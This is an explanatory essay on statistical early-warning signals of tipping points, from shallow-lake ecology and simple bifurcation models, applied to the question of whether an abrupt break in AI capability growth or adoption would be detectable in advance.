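# Early-warning signals of critical transitions applied to AI progress

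## What a tipping point is, and what it would mean for AI

A tipping point is a level of outside pressure at which a system stops returning to its usual state and moves to a different one, often quickly and sometimes for good. Lakes, climates, fish stocks and financial markets may have them. Over the past few decades, ecologists, climate scientists and economists have looked for statistical signs that a system is approaching a tipping point, in the hope of acting in time.

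The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect AI progress to break from its present course into much faster growth. Others expect AI to spread as earlier technologies did, through firms and institutions that change slowly. If a break is possible, it matters whether the data would show warning signs first. The methods for detecting such signs come from other fields, and a lake is the easiest example to learn them from.

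### A lake with two states

Land reclamation created Lake Veluwe, in the central Netherlands, in 1957. The lake is large and on average 1.5 metres deep. For about a decade its water was clear to the bottom, and meadows of stonewort, an underwater plant, grew across its bed. Meanwhile, sewage works and streams from farmland added phosphorus. By the early 1970s the stonewort had gone and blooms of cyanobacteria clouded the water all year. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues) traces the decline and slow recovery over some thirty years.

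Four terms describe what happened. The state variable (x) is the quantity whose fluctuations an observer watches, here the cloudiness of the water. The driver (p) is a slowly changing condition that pushes the system towards or away from an abrupt change, here phosphorus. An equilibrium is a state to which the system returns after a small disturbance. For example, after a storm stirs up mud, the mud settles and the lake is clear again. The tipping point is the value of the driver at which the current equilibrium disappears or loses stability.

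A shallow lake can have two equilibria, one clear and one turbid, because each state maintains itself. Underwater plants keep the water clear by holding down the mud, taking up nutrients and sheltering the tiny animals that graze on algae. Turbid water blocks the light that plants need, so they can't grow back and clear it. *Alternative Equilibria in Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, Hosper and colleagues, 1993) pictures the lake as a marble in a landscape. At low phosphorus the landscape has one valley, the clear state, and at high phosphorus it has one valley, the turbid state. In between, it has both valleys, separated by a hill. As phosphorus rises, the clear valley shrinks, so a disturbance the lake would once have absorbed can push the marble over the hill. If phosphorus keeps rising, the clear valley eventually vanishes and the marble rolls into the turbid one even without a disturbance.

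In 1979 the Dutch authorities cut the phosphorus load on Lake Veluwe from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. Algae soon declined, with chlorophyll, the usual measure of them, falling from peaks above 200 micrograms per litre to around 50. But the water stayed murky because wind and bream, a fish that feeds by digging in the lake bed, kept the mud in suspension. The clear state had disappeared when phosphorus rose above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and it returned only when phosphorus fell below 0.10. Ecologists call this hysteresis, meaning that the system recovers along a different path from its decline, so restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state. Even with less phosphorus, the lake did not clear fully until bream numbers also fell. Commercial fishing cut them from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare during the 1990s, the stonewort spread into deeper water,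 and from 1996 the whole lake was clear. Ibelings and colleagues note that field data alone cannot formally prove which cause had which effect.

Researchers disagree about how far lakes in general behave like this. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, compared data from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States with simulated lakes, some with two equilibria and some without. The real lakes matched the simulated lakes that did not have two equilibria. Once the researchers averaged over five years, nutrients explained more than 80 per cent of the variation in chlorophyll, and the lakes did not fall into one group with clear water and another with turbid water. Erik Jeppesen, who worked on the 1993 paper, also worked on this one.

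The two findings can be reconciled, because whether a system appears to have a tipping point can depend on what one measures. Davidson and colleagues measured chlorophyll. In Lake Veluwe, chlorophyll also responded to falling phosphorus without much delay, but the plants and the mud did not. An observer tracking algae would have seen a lake responding roughly in proportion to phosphorus, while one tracking transparency would have seen a lake that failed to recover as phosphorus fell.

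### The hope of generic warning signs

A lake manager can know that a tipping point exists without knowing where it is. *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* uses a computer model of lake ecology to calculate the switch points, and finds that they are lower for lakes that are larger, deeper or hold their water longer. Nobody has a model good enough to locate the threshold for the climate or a financial market. Observing the system's current state may not help much either, since a lake can stay clear almost until it turns murky.

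*Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 review by Scheffer, Bascompte and other ecologists, climate scientists and economists, argued that very different systems behave alike when they are close to a tipping point. The pull back towards equilibrium weakens, so the system recovers more slowly from small shocks and its fluctuations grow larger and slower. Statistical changes like these, which tend to precede a tipping point, are called early-warning signals. The review collected candidate examples from ancient climate shifts, desert vegetation, fish stocks, epileptic seizures and stock markets.

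If that is right, an observer can get a warning without understanding the mechanism. This is most appealing for systems with only one history. Researchers can study hundreds of lakes and learn from experience where they tip, but there is only one climate, and Scheffer and colleagues singled it out as a case with few similar transitions to learn from. AI is in the same position, with a short record and no earlier transition of the kind people worry about.

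They cautioned, though, that the signals help to judge whether a transition is becoming more likely only where there is already some reason to suspect that one could occur. They also listed ways a transition can come without warning. A rare extreme event can throw a system out of its valley while the valley is still deep, and outside conditions can change so fast that the system never approaches a threshold gradually. There can also be too few measurements to show a real trend. The signals can also give a false alarm when the shocks hitting a system change but the system itself does not.

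### Three changes that go by one name

A regime change is a lasting shift to different dynamics, whatever its cause. A tipping point is one mechanism that can cause such a shift. In AI, "tipping point" can refer to at least three events, which have different state variables and drivers.

One possible regime change is in how AI gets made. AI systems already do part of the research that produces better AI systems, a feedback called the AI research loop. While people remain the bottleneck, the loop contributes to the pace of progress but doesn't determine it. The regime would change if the loop became self-sustaining, with each generation of systems speeding up the next by enough to keep the acceleration going. The state variable here is the growth rate of AI capability, and the driver is something like the share of research that AI can do. Detecting such a change requires a measure of capability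 over time, and two are in common use. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

A second possibility is that a new ability appears abruptly in a particular model, or line of models, as developers train it for longer or make it larger. The state variable is performance on some task, and the driver is the amount of training or the size of the model. This can happen without a research loop. The abruptness can also be partly a matter of viewpoint. The world was shocked when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, yet researchers could afterwards plot years of steady improvement leading up to the win.

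The way people work could also have a tipping point. A firm's decision to rebuild its operations around AI depends on what its customers, suppliers, competitors and regulators do, and their decisions depend partly on the firm's. Scheffer and colleagues describe a broad class of systems made of coupled units, in which each unit tends towards the state of its neighbours. Their examples include people's attitudes, markets and habitat patches. Such systems can stay the same for a long time and then have their units switch together. Here the state variable would be the share of work organised around AI, and the drivers would be AI's price and usefulness. The change could show hysteresis, because a firm that has dismantled its old way of working will not rebuild it just because the price of AI has gone up a little.

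Any of these events can happen without the others, so a warning about one would be weak evidence about the rest. A research loop could accelerate sharply inside a few companies while hospitals and courts carried on as before, or an industry could reorganise around models that had stopped improving.

Discussions of regime change in AI often treat different kinds of tipping point as one. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) proposes five tests for whether AI has departed from ordinary technological progress. He asks whether simple scaling trends still predict performance, whether systems materially improve themselves without human oversight, whether audits and incident reports still keep harm in check, whether computing power, energy and data still limit growth, and whether labour markets, schools and law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. The self-improvement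 test concerns the research loop and the last test concerns adoption, while the scaling test would detect a break in capability from any cause. The checklist is sensible, but its tests detect a change only once it is under way, and an early-warning signal has to come sooner.

### Whether anything would show beforehand

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* grants that METR's measure has followed a fairly smooth curve but argues that this is not reassuring, because a smooth change in a cause can produce a sudden change in its effect. The page is on the website for the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Its example is nuclear fission. The reaction dies out if each neutron releases on average slightly less than one further neutron, and runs away if each releases slightly more than one. Adding a little uranium can move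 the reaction from the first case to the second, even though the individual atoms are no different.

The site's other example is the human brain, which is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but otherwise built much like it. Our ancestors' brains grew by small steps, and at some point a species appeared that could travel to the moon. Nobody knows which step mattered, so nobody can tell how far a present-day AI system is from a similar threshold. The missing piece might be better long-term memory, greater size, or the ability to build smarter AIs. If Anyone Builds It concludes that we are "flying blind". It adds that its case against building superintelligence does not depend on a sudden takeoff, which would only shorten the time left to act.

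The fission example supports a weaker conclusion than the site draws from it. Someone who measures the right quantity can see a self-sustaining chain reaction coming. If each neutron yields 0.9 new ones on average, a single stray neutron starts a chain that averages ten neutrons, including the first. At 0.99, the average is a hundred, and the chain takes longer to die out. The bursts grow larger and last longer as the threshold approaches, which is the kind of sign early-warning researchers look for. The brain example is harder to answer because nobody can name the quantity to watch. The site therefore makes a strong argument about our ignorance, but it does not establish that thresholds in AI would leave no trace.

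Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, hold an opposing view, which they set out in an essay and restated in 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society, but slowly. They place four steps between a new capability and its effect on society: building the model, turning it into a product, people learning to use it, and organisations and laws adapting. Each step can happen only so fast, and the last often requires many parties to act together. They point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan writes that transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

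They argue that people don't necessarily use a capability once it is available. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. That figure is from 2025 and describes one product, and they note that the next version, which chose the model automatically, raised it sharply. Use can therefore lag far behind access, but a design change can quickly close part of the gap, which fits their theory less well.

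*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, so faster progress in the laboratory would not by itself count against it. The paper extends this prediction to self-improving AI, arguing that many limits on what AI can do come from regulation, institutions and other people, and that a better technical design cannot remove them. A footnote concedes that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement. A forum reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that effects may arrive gradually at first and still end in something unlike any earlier technology. The objection is logically sound, since a lake filling with phosphorus can also look unremarkable for years before it suddenly turns murky.

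The two sides are largely talking about different regime changes. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with the research loop and sudden abilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with adoption, so both could be right. They disagree about whether a sufficiently capable AI could get past the institutions that slow everything else down.

On the threshold view, capability curves may keep climbing much as before and then leave their old path, so a steady trend is not evidence that the threshold is far off. This makes the view hard to test in advance. On the normal-technology view, an observer should see a persistent gap, with capability scores rising fast, everyday use rising more slowly and institutions changing more slowly still. If regulated professions began reorganising within months, that would count against this second view long before the process was complete. Narayanan and Kapoor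 plan an "early warning system", a leaderboard for AI agents that would identify when agents have crossed capability thresholds in various fields. They say it is meant to provide awareness of the present, not to predict, so it is closer to a set of milestones than to an early-warning signal in the ecologists' sense.

Research on critical transitions also allows for the trend to stay smooth, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, while setbacks and spurts around it take longer to fade. A chart of the trend alone would not show this. Detecting it would take many closely spaced measurements, and progress would need an equilibrium, or at least a steady rate of growth, to return to after each disturbance.

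## Critical slowing down and how it is measured

A short equation shows why disturbances fade more slowly near a tipping point:

dx/dt = p − x²

Here x is the state variable, p is the driver, and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. The system is at rest when that speed is zero, which happens when x is √p or −√p. If x is slightly above √p, then x² exceeds p, so the speed is negative and x falls back. If x is slightly below √p, it rises again. So √p is a stable equilibrium, the valley where the marble rests in the lake example. Near −√p the speed has the opposite signs, so any small displacement grows, which makes −√p the hilltop. As p falls, the valley and the hilltop move towards each other. They meet at p = 0, and once p is negative there is no equilibrium and x keeps falling. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation.

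*Early-warning indicators in the dynamic regime* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2016) sets out the mathematical conditions under which very different systems reduce to the equation near a fold, so the equation is not a model of any particular lake or market. Phosphorus in a lake rises towards the tipping point while p falls towards it, but this is only a difference of sign.

### From slow recovery to larger fluctuations

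Let y be the distance of x from its equilibrium, so that x = √p + y. Substituting this into the equation gives dy/dt = −2√p·y − y². For a small displacement, y² is much smaller than y and can be ignored, which leaves dy/dt = −ky, where k = 2√p is the return rate. The displacement shrinks exponentially, and a fraction exp(−kt) of it is left after time t. When p is 1, k is 2, and half of any displacement disappears within 0.35 units of time. When p is 0.04, k is 0.4, and the same recovery takes 1.73 units. Critical slowing down is this fall of k towards zero as the system approaches the tipping point.

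An observer rarely sees a single clean recovery, because new shocks keep arriving. The simplest assumption is that the shocks are random, independent from one moment to the next, and of constant size σ. Two effects then compete. In a short time dt, the pull towards equilibrium reduces the variance V of the fluctuations by 2kV·dt, while fresh shocks add σ²·dt. The two balance when

V = σ²/(2k)

A weaker pull therefore means larger fluctuations, even though the shocks are no bigger than before.

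The fluctuations also last longer, which raises the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between one observation and the next. If observations are a time Δ apart, a fraction exp(−kΔ) of each displacement remains at the next observation, and the rest of the next value comes from new, independent shocks. The lag-1 autocorrelation is therefore exp(−kΔ), which approaches 1 as k approaches 0.

| Driver p | Equilibrium √p | Return rate k | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation (Δ = 0.5) |
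|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25σ² | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5σ² | 0.61 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.25σ² | 0.82 |

Variance rises fivefold from the top row to the bottom, and autocorrelation more than doubles. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) derives the same indicators for use with sound recordings, and *Buffering variability in cell regulation motifs close to criticality* (2022) applies them to the circuits that regulate living cells.

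The table also shows that much of the change comes late, since the return rate has only halved when the driver has covered three quarters of the distance to the tipping point. The square of the return rate is easier to work with. Because k² = 4p, it falls in a straight line if p falls steadily, and one can extend the line to see when it would reach zero. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn this into a forecast for a fixed period ahead, and several ways the forecast can fail. The driver may change speed or turn back. Another part of the system, with its own return rate, may become the slowest to recover. The straight line also holds only close to the fold, and nobody knows beforehand how close.

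A random shock may carry the system over the hilltop long before k reaches zero. With σ = 0.1, the hilltop is 2 units from the valley at p = 1, or 40 standard deviations of the fluctuations. At p = 0.04, it is only 0.4 units away and the fluctuations have grown, so the distance is fewer than 4 standard deviations. Ritchie and Sieber calculated that, with much larger shocks, a system had about an 80 per cent chance of having tipped by the time p had drifted from 1 to 0.25. Both indicators rose along the way, but the system would probably have tipped before k reached zero.

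### Lopsided fluctuations

The small term y², which the derivation left out, produces another possible signal because it weakens the pull back towards equilibrium on the side facing the hilltop. At p = 0.04, the pull is 0.03 after a displacement of 0.1 towards the hilltop and 0.05 after an equal displacement the other way. At p = 1, the two pulls are nearly equal, at 0.19 and 0.21. Close to the tipping point, the system therefore spends longer on its excursions towards the hilltop, and its distribution grows a longer tail on that side. Skewness measures this asymmetry, and may rise or fall depending on whether the other state lies above or below the present one.

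Dakos (2011), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, points out that skewness arises because an unstable equilibrium approaches the stable state from one side, not because of critical slowing down. Larger shocks can also raise skewness by pushing the system closer to that equilibrium, even when the system's underlying stability has not changed. Skewness is therefore useful mainly as supporting evidence.

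### Disturbing the system on purpose

The most direct way to measure the return rate, k, is to push the system and time its recovery. If a displacement of 0.1 shrinks to 0.0135 after one unit of time, k is 2, and if it shrinks only to 0.067, k is 0.4. The calculation doesn't depend on natural shocks having stayed the same size. Dakos compared the proposed indicators in three models of land turning to desert and found that only longer recovery time after a disturbance worked reliably in all three.

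The push can be small because the test measures how the system behaves close to equilibrium, so it need not risk tipping the system. But a small push can be hard to detect among the natural fluctuations. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.04, those fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.11, slightly more than the size of the push, so an experimenter would have to repeat the test many times and average the results. This is impractical for most natural systems. Where a system consists of many connected patches, disturbing one patch may be enough. In models of fragmented animal populations, recovery from a local disturbance slowed as the whole population approached extinction.

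### From a time series to a signal

When researchers can't disturb a system to measure how quickly it recovers, they have to estimate this from its natural fluctuations. *Methods for detecting early warnings of critical transitions in time series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) sets out what has become a standard procedure and tests it on simulated data with a known tipping point. The simulation modelled a stock of biomass, such as pasture, under slowly increasing grazing. Over 1,000 time steps the grazing rate rose past its critical value, and the stock collapsed at about step 970.

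They kept only the data from before the collapse and checked that the observations were evenly spaced. Filling gaps by interpolation is risky, because an invented value resembles its neighbours and so raises the autocorrelation. They then removed the trend by subtracting a smooth curve, calculated as an average that gave most weight to nearby points. This left the fluctuations around the moving equilibrium.

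Dakos and colleagues then slid a window of 485 observations, half the series, along these fluctuations one step at a time. At each position they computed the autocorrelation, standard deviation and skewness inside the window, which produced a new time series for each indicator. The autocorrelation also gives an estimate of the return rate, k = −ln(autocorrelation)/Δ, where Δ is the time step. For example, a measured autocorrelation of 0.82 at a time step of 0.5 gives k = 0.4.

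Kendall's tau measures how consistently an indicator rises. It compares every pair of points in the series, counts how often the later one is higher, subtracts how often it is lower, and divides by the number of pairs. A series that always rises scores 1, one that always falls scores −1, and one with no overall direction scores about 0. The autocorrelation scored 0.94.

A high tau can arise by chance, because each window shares 484 of its 485 observations with the next, so the indicator moves smoothly and can drift upwards for a long time. Dakos and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 surrogate series, artificial data with the same typical size and persistence of fluctuations but no approaching tipping point, and analysed them the same way. At most one of the 1,000 showed as strong a rise in autocorrelation as the simulated stock. For standard deviation, 7.3 per cent showed as strong a rise,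 which misses the usual 5 per cent standard, and the trend in skewness was no stronger than chance would produce. So one of the three indicators passed at the settings the researchers first chose, in a system designed to tip, with almost a thousand evenly spaced observations and no gaps.

Whether a rise looks significant can also depend on the kind of surrogate it is compared with. A common method breaks the series into waves of different frequencies, keeps the size of each wave and randomizes its timing. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that this can be the wrong comparison when the data have gaps or when a simpler random process describes them better.

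### How the analyst's choices create or hide a signal

Removing too little of the trend can create a false signal. Suppose σ = 0.1 and p = 1, which makes the true variance of the fluctuations 0.0025. If the equilibrium drifts in a straight line by 0.2 within the window and the analyst doesn't remove this drift, it adds 0.0033 to the measured variance, more than doubling it. The drift also makes neighbouring observations more alike, which raises the autocorrelation. If the trend steepens, both indicators keep rising even though the return rate does not change.

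Removing too much when detrending can hide a real signal. As the system slows down, its fluctuations last longer and look more like a trend, so a very flexible curve follows them closely and subtracting it removes them. Dakos and colleagues saw this happen when they varied the width of their smoothing average. With the narrowest averages, the standard deviation trended downward, although the simulated stock was heading for collapse. Autocorrelation rose at every setting they tried.

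Methods that use no window have a similar problem. One such method fits a statistical model in which each value depends on earlier ones and the strength of that dependence may change over time. On the same simulated data, a model using only the previous value showed a clear loss of stability, with a tau of 0.74. A model using the previous three values fitted the data almost as well, but its tau was only 0.16. Both choices were defensible, and an analyst who tried only the second model might have seen little cause for concern.

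A short window gives noisy estimates, while a long one mixes old conditions with new and responds late. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, give formulas for the noise. With n observations, the standard error of an estimated autocorrelation ρ is about √((1 − ρ²)/n). Suppose an analyst compares an early window with a late one and accepts a rise only if it exceeds twice the sum of the two standard errors. In the worked example, detecting the full rise from 0.37 to 0.82 then takes about 45 observations per window. Detecting the change earlier, when k has only halved and autocorrelation is 0.61, takes about 210.

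These requirements can limit the period in which a warning is possible. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen simulated an ocean current whose driver moved steadily to the tipping point over 110 years. With a 50-year window, the rise in variance became detectable only about 47 years before the tipping point. In roughly the last 16 years, the average wait for a random shock to tip the current was shorter than the window, so the signal no longer helped. Detecting the rise in autocorrelation 47 years ahead would have required a window of about 75 years.

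Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that variance is the more reliable indicator, whereas Dakos found autocorrelation more robust. The formulas explain much of the disagreement. Variance depends on σ as well as k, so it is misleading when the shocks change size. Autocorrelation avoids this problem because it depends only on k and the time between observations. The Ditlevsens assumed constant shocks and asked how much data each indicator needs, and they found that variance needed less for their monthly record. An analyst who does not know whether the shocks have changed has more reason to trust autocorrelation, and a rise in both indicators is better evidence than a rise in either alone.

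### The conditions behind the derivation

The link between a rising indicator and an approaching tipping point depends on five conditions. Du Plessis and colleagues give a similar list and note that researchers often leave such assumptions unstated and that it is often unclear how to check them. There is no accepted way to calculate the probability that the conditions hold, so the error bars on a forecast leave out what may be its largest source of error.

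1. The system has a stable equilibrium, and the approaching change is one in which that equilibrium weakens. Without an equilibrium there is no return rate to measure. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) observes that early work on warning signals often assumed a fold without saying so, and argues for fitting and testing explicit models instead. Other kinds of tipping point exist. In a Hopf bifurcation, for instance, a steady system begins to oscillate. The return rate still falls to zero, but in proportion to p and not to its square root, so a forecast based on the fold would give the wrong date. Some abrupt changes involve no slowing down at all.

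2. The driver changes slowly compared with the system's recovery. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, tested how slowly. They simulated thousands of series with the driver moving towards a fold and thousands with it standing still, and checked whether the indicators could tell them apart. With the best choice of window, they could do so only if the system's response time was less than about a tenth of the time over which the driver changed. With a poor choice, it had to be less than a hundredth. None of the six parts of the climate system for which Clarke and colleagues estimate this ratio falls below a tenth. When the driver moves too fast, the system lags behind and the indicators respond late. Ritchie and Sieber simulated a driver that approached a fold and then retreated, and autocorrelation went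 on rising after the danger had begun to recede. One remedy is to compare many places at a single moment, which needs no window in time. Clarke and colleagues found that this tolerates a driver about ten times faster, provided that the places do not influence one another strongly. If they all move together, they amount to a single observation.

3. The shocks are small, independent of one another and of constant size. If they grow, variance rises with no loss of stability. Large shocks also carry the system to where the y² term matters, and the simple formula then understates the variance. Some systems have shocks that are mostly small but occasionally enormous. For a standard family of such shocks, *Early warning signs of critical transitions* (2023) shows that the variance never settles on a finite value, so it can climb while the driver stands still. Shocks that persist from one moment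 to the next cause a different problem. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that they push autocorrelation above the value the formula gives, and that detecting a rise then takes longer windows.

4. The observer sees the state variable itself. In practice most records contain measurement error, and many track a stand-in for the quantity of interest. Take again a system with σ = 0.1 and p = 1, whose true autocorrelation is 0.37. If random measurement error adds 0.01 to the variance, the measured autocorrelation is only 0.07. Now suppose the instruments improve until the error disappears. The measured value climbs from 0.07 to 0.37, which looks like a strong warning, although nothing has happened to the system. Du Plessis and colleagues add that averaging, smoothing and merging records from different instruments can all change the indicators, and recommend repeating the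 analysis on every version of the data that one could reasonably defend.

5. The observations come faster than the system recovers. With a step of 0.5, autocorrelation in the worked example rises from 0.37 to 0.82. With a step of 5, it rises from almost zero to 0.14, because nearly every disturbance has faded before the next observation, and a change that small is hard to distinguish from chance. Taking averages over longer periods, or collecting old records, does not restore what happened between observations. Dakos and colleagues note that many monitoring programmes deliberately space their measurements far enough apart to avoid autocorrelation, which suits most statistical tests but removes the evidence that this one depends on.

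## Flickering, and abrupt changes that come without slowing down

Critical slowing down appears when a valley grows shallower while the shocks stay small. If the shocks are large, a system with two valleys can cross the hill between them long before either valley disappears. For example, a storm might turn a clear lake murky for a few years, until a harsh winter kills the bream and the water clears again. Ecologists call such repeated jumps flickering. *Flickering as an early warning signal* (2013) argues that these jumps are informative because they show that a second state exists and that disturbances can already push the system into it.

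### A record with two peaks

A histogram of a flickering record gives a rough map of the landscape. It has one peak for each state, with a dip between the peaks because the system crosses the hilltop quickly. If the shocks have a constant size σ, the hilltop is (σ²/2)·ln R higher than a valley floor. Here R is how many times more often the system is at that valley floor than at the hilltop, and it falls as the state becomes less secure.

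Flickering also changes the usual indicators. Suppose a lake's clear and turbid states lie 1 unit apart, with fluctuations of variance 0.01 around each. The variance of the whole record is 0.01 if the lake stays clear, 0.10 if it spends a tenth of its time in the turbid state, and 0.26 if it divides its time equally between the two. Skewness is zero in the first case, about 2.3 in the second, and zero again in the third, where two equal peaks make the histogram symmetrical.

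How flickering affects autocorrelation depends on the time between samples. Suppose a lake divides its time equally between two states and is sampled every four years. If it stays in each state for 40 years on average, neighbouring samples usually come from the same state and the autocorrelation is about 0.8. If it stays for only two years on average, it often switches more than once between samples and the autocorrelation is close to zero.

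### The disputed record from Lake Erhai

Rong Wang and colleagues looked for flickering in Lake Erhai, in south-western China, which became eutrophic, or overloaded with nutrients, around 2001. *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition* (2012) combines a mathematical model with the sediment record of the lake's diatoms, single-celled algae whose glassy shells survive in the mud. In both the model and the record, variance began to rise 10 to 30 years before the shift, while autocorrelation and skewness fell. Wang and colleagues concluded that the lake had been flickering.

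A change in recovery speed alone can't produce this combination, because critical slowing down raises both variance and autocorrelation, and faster recovery lowers both. Large shocks that pushed the lake back and forth between two states would fit the data. An analyst who waited for both indicators to rise, a sensible precaution against false alarms, would have missed this warning.

The pattern does not identify flickering, however. *Flickering as an early warning signal* finds that flickering often raises variance, autocorrelation and skewness, much as slowing down does. The example above suggests that results differ because autocorrelation depends on the spacing of the samples, and skewness on how evenly the system divides its time between states. Rising variance with falling autocorrelation can also have another cause. *Early warning signals for critical transitions in a thermoacoustic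 system* reports it in a laboratory device in which heat and sound reinforce each other. Autocorrelation fell as the device approached its critical point under ordinary background noise, but rose when a loudspeaker added more noise. The paper attributes the inconsistency to its reliance on a single run.

The Erhai result is disputed. Carstensen, Telford and Birks (2013), in *Diatom flickering prior to regime shift*, argued that it may reflect how Wang and colleagues processed the data more than it reflects the diatoms. Layers of mud seldom cover equal spans of time, so an analyst has to process a sediment record before computing its autocorrelation. Wang, Dearing and colleagues (2013) responded to the criticism in *Wang et al. reply*. The model shows that a lake could flicker in this way, but one disputed core is weak evidence that Erhai did.

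### Jumps caused by chance

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguish three mechanisms of tipping in *Tipping points in open systems*, which can act together. In bifurcation-induced tipping, as in the lake example, the equilibrium disappears. In noise-induced tipping, random shocks carry the system out of a valley that has not changed. In rate-induced tipping, the valley moves too fast for the system to follow.

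The equation dx/dt = p − x², with p held at 1, illustrates the noise-induced case. Its return rate is always 2. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2015) uses a standard formula for the average wait before chance carries a system over a hill. For this valley, the formula gives roughly π·exp(8/(3σ²)), where σ is the size of the shocks. The wait is about 135,000 units of time when σ = 0.5 and about 45 when σ = 1, so the risk depends strongly on the size of the shocks. But as long as σ stays constant, variance and autocorrelation do too, and the record just before the jump looks like the record from any earlier period.

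Autocorrelation and variance do rise during the jump itself, because successive observations move in the same direction and away from the usual range. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, explain that large excursions are rare but fast. The wait for one grows exponentially with the square of its size relative to the shocks, while its duration grows only with the logarithm of that ratio.

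Systems that tip by chance can mislead anyone who studies past collapses. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that could tip only by chance and picked out the runs that had tipped. Those runs were more likely than the rest to show rising indicators, although the same process had generated all of them. The title refers to the courtroom error of concluding that a defendant is unlikely to be innocent because the evidence would be unlikely if they were. Similarly, a researcher who collects records because they contain a collapse will find more apparent warnings than a fair sample would show.

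Another ecologist, John Drake, suggested that forecasters could exploit this bias to predict chance transitions. Boettiger and Hastings replied by simulating a system with only one valley, which cannot tip. They selected the runs that had strayed at least 4 units (about 3.6 standard deviations) from equilibrium and found the same upward trends. The trends therefore show only that a large excursion is under way, whether or not it ends in a transition. They also last no longer than the excursion, which may leave no time to act. A manager who cannot foresee the jump can still make it less likely by reducing the shocks or deepening the valley.

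### A valley that moves too fast

Ashwin and colleagues illustrate rate-induced tipping with a small change to the equation for a fold:

dx/dt = (x + p)² − m

With m = 1 and p held fixed, the system has a valley at x = −p − 1 and a hilltop at x = −p + 1. Changing p moves both by the same amount, so they stay 2 units apart. The return rate is 2√m = 2 at every fixed value of p, so no value of p is a tipping point.

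Now let p rise at a steady speed v, and let z = x + p be the system's position relative to the moving landscape. Because z changes with both x and p, its equation is

dz/dt = z² − (m − v)

The system can settle only if v is less than m, in which case it settles at z = −√(m − v), behind the valley floor at z = −1. At v = 0.5 it trails the floor by 0.29 units and follows it indefinitely. At v = 1.1 the equation becomes dz/dt = z² + 0.1, which is positive everywhere, so the system never settles. Starting from the valley floor, it takes about 8 units of time to drift up to the hilltop and less than 1 more to run away. If p stopped changing during those 8 units, the system would slide back to the valley floor.

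| Speed v | Where the system settles (z) | Return rate if p stops | Return rate while p moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −0.71 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | −0.32 | 2 | 0.63 |
| 1.1 | nowhere | 2 | none |

The last column shows why researchers disagree about whether this kind of tipping gives a warning. Ashwin and colleagues see it as separate from loss of stability, and no stability is lost when p is frozen. But they also show that, for a steady drift, the moving system reaches a fold when v equals m. If the speed builds up gradually, disturbances fade more and more slowly and the usual indicators should rise, but they have no time to rise if the speed jumps from 0.5 to 1.1.

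Ritchie and Sieber examined a more realistic case, in which p climbs from 0 to 3, speeding up and then easing off. Without shocks, this climb tips the system only if its peak speed exceeds 3. That is three times the limit for a steady drift, because the fast stretch is short. They set the peak speed slightly below 3 and added small shocks, so that some runs would tip. Autocorrelation had only just begun to rise when p was moving fastest, and variance rose noticeably only later. The system was most likely to tip about 1.5 time units after the peak speed. The indicators rose before that, but p had almost finished climbing when they did, so slowing it in response would have achieved little.

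The danger is easy to overlook if safety limits cover only the driver's level. Ritchie and Sieber cite a model of peat soil that is stable at every fixed air temperature, yet releases a burst of carbon if the air warms too quickly. In such a system, it makes more sense to watch how fast the driver changes relative to how fast the system recovers. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) estimates the chance of tipping for this type of model, but the estimate requires knowing the model's equation. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) proposes signals for both mechanisms, using toy data and simulations of an Atlantic current.

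### Systems with no resting point, and systems spread over space

Some systems never settle at a resting point, so there is no return rate to measure. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes two such models by Alan Hastings and D. B. Wysham. In one, three species in a food chain migrate among six patches of habitat. Their numbers fluctuate chaotically, but all three survive. A small increase in environmental randomness then wipes out the top predator, and the remaining species fall into a regular cycle. Neither the variance nor the skewness of any population changes beforehand. In the other model, a single species spread over eight patches switches between wild fluctuations and regular cycles with no change in conditions.

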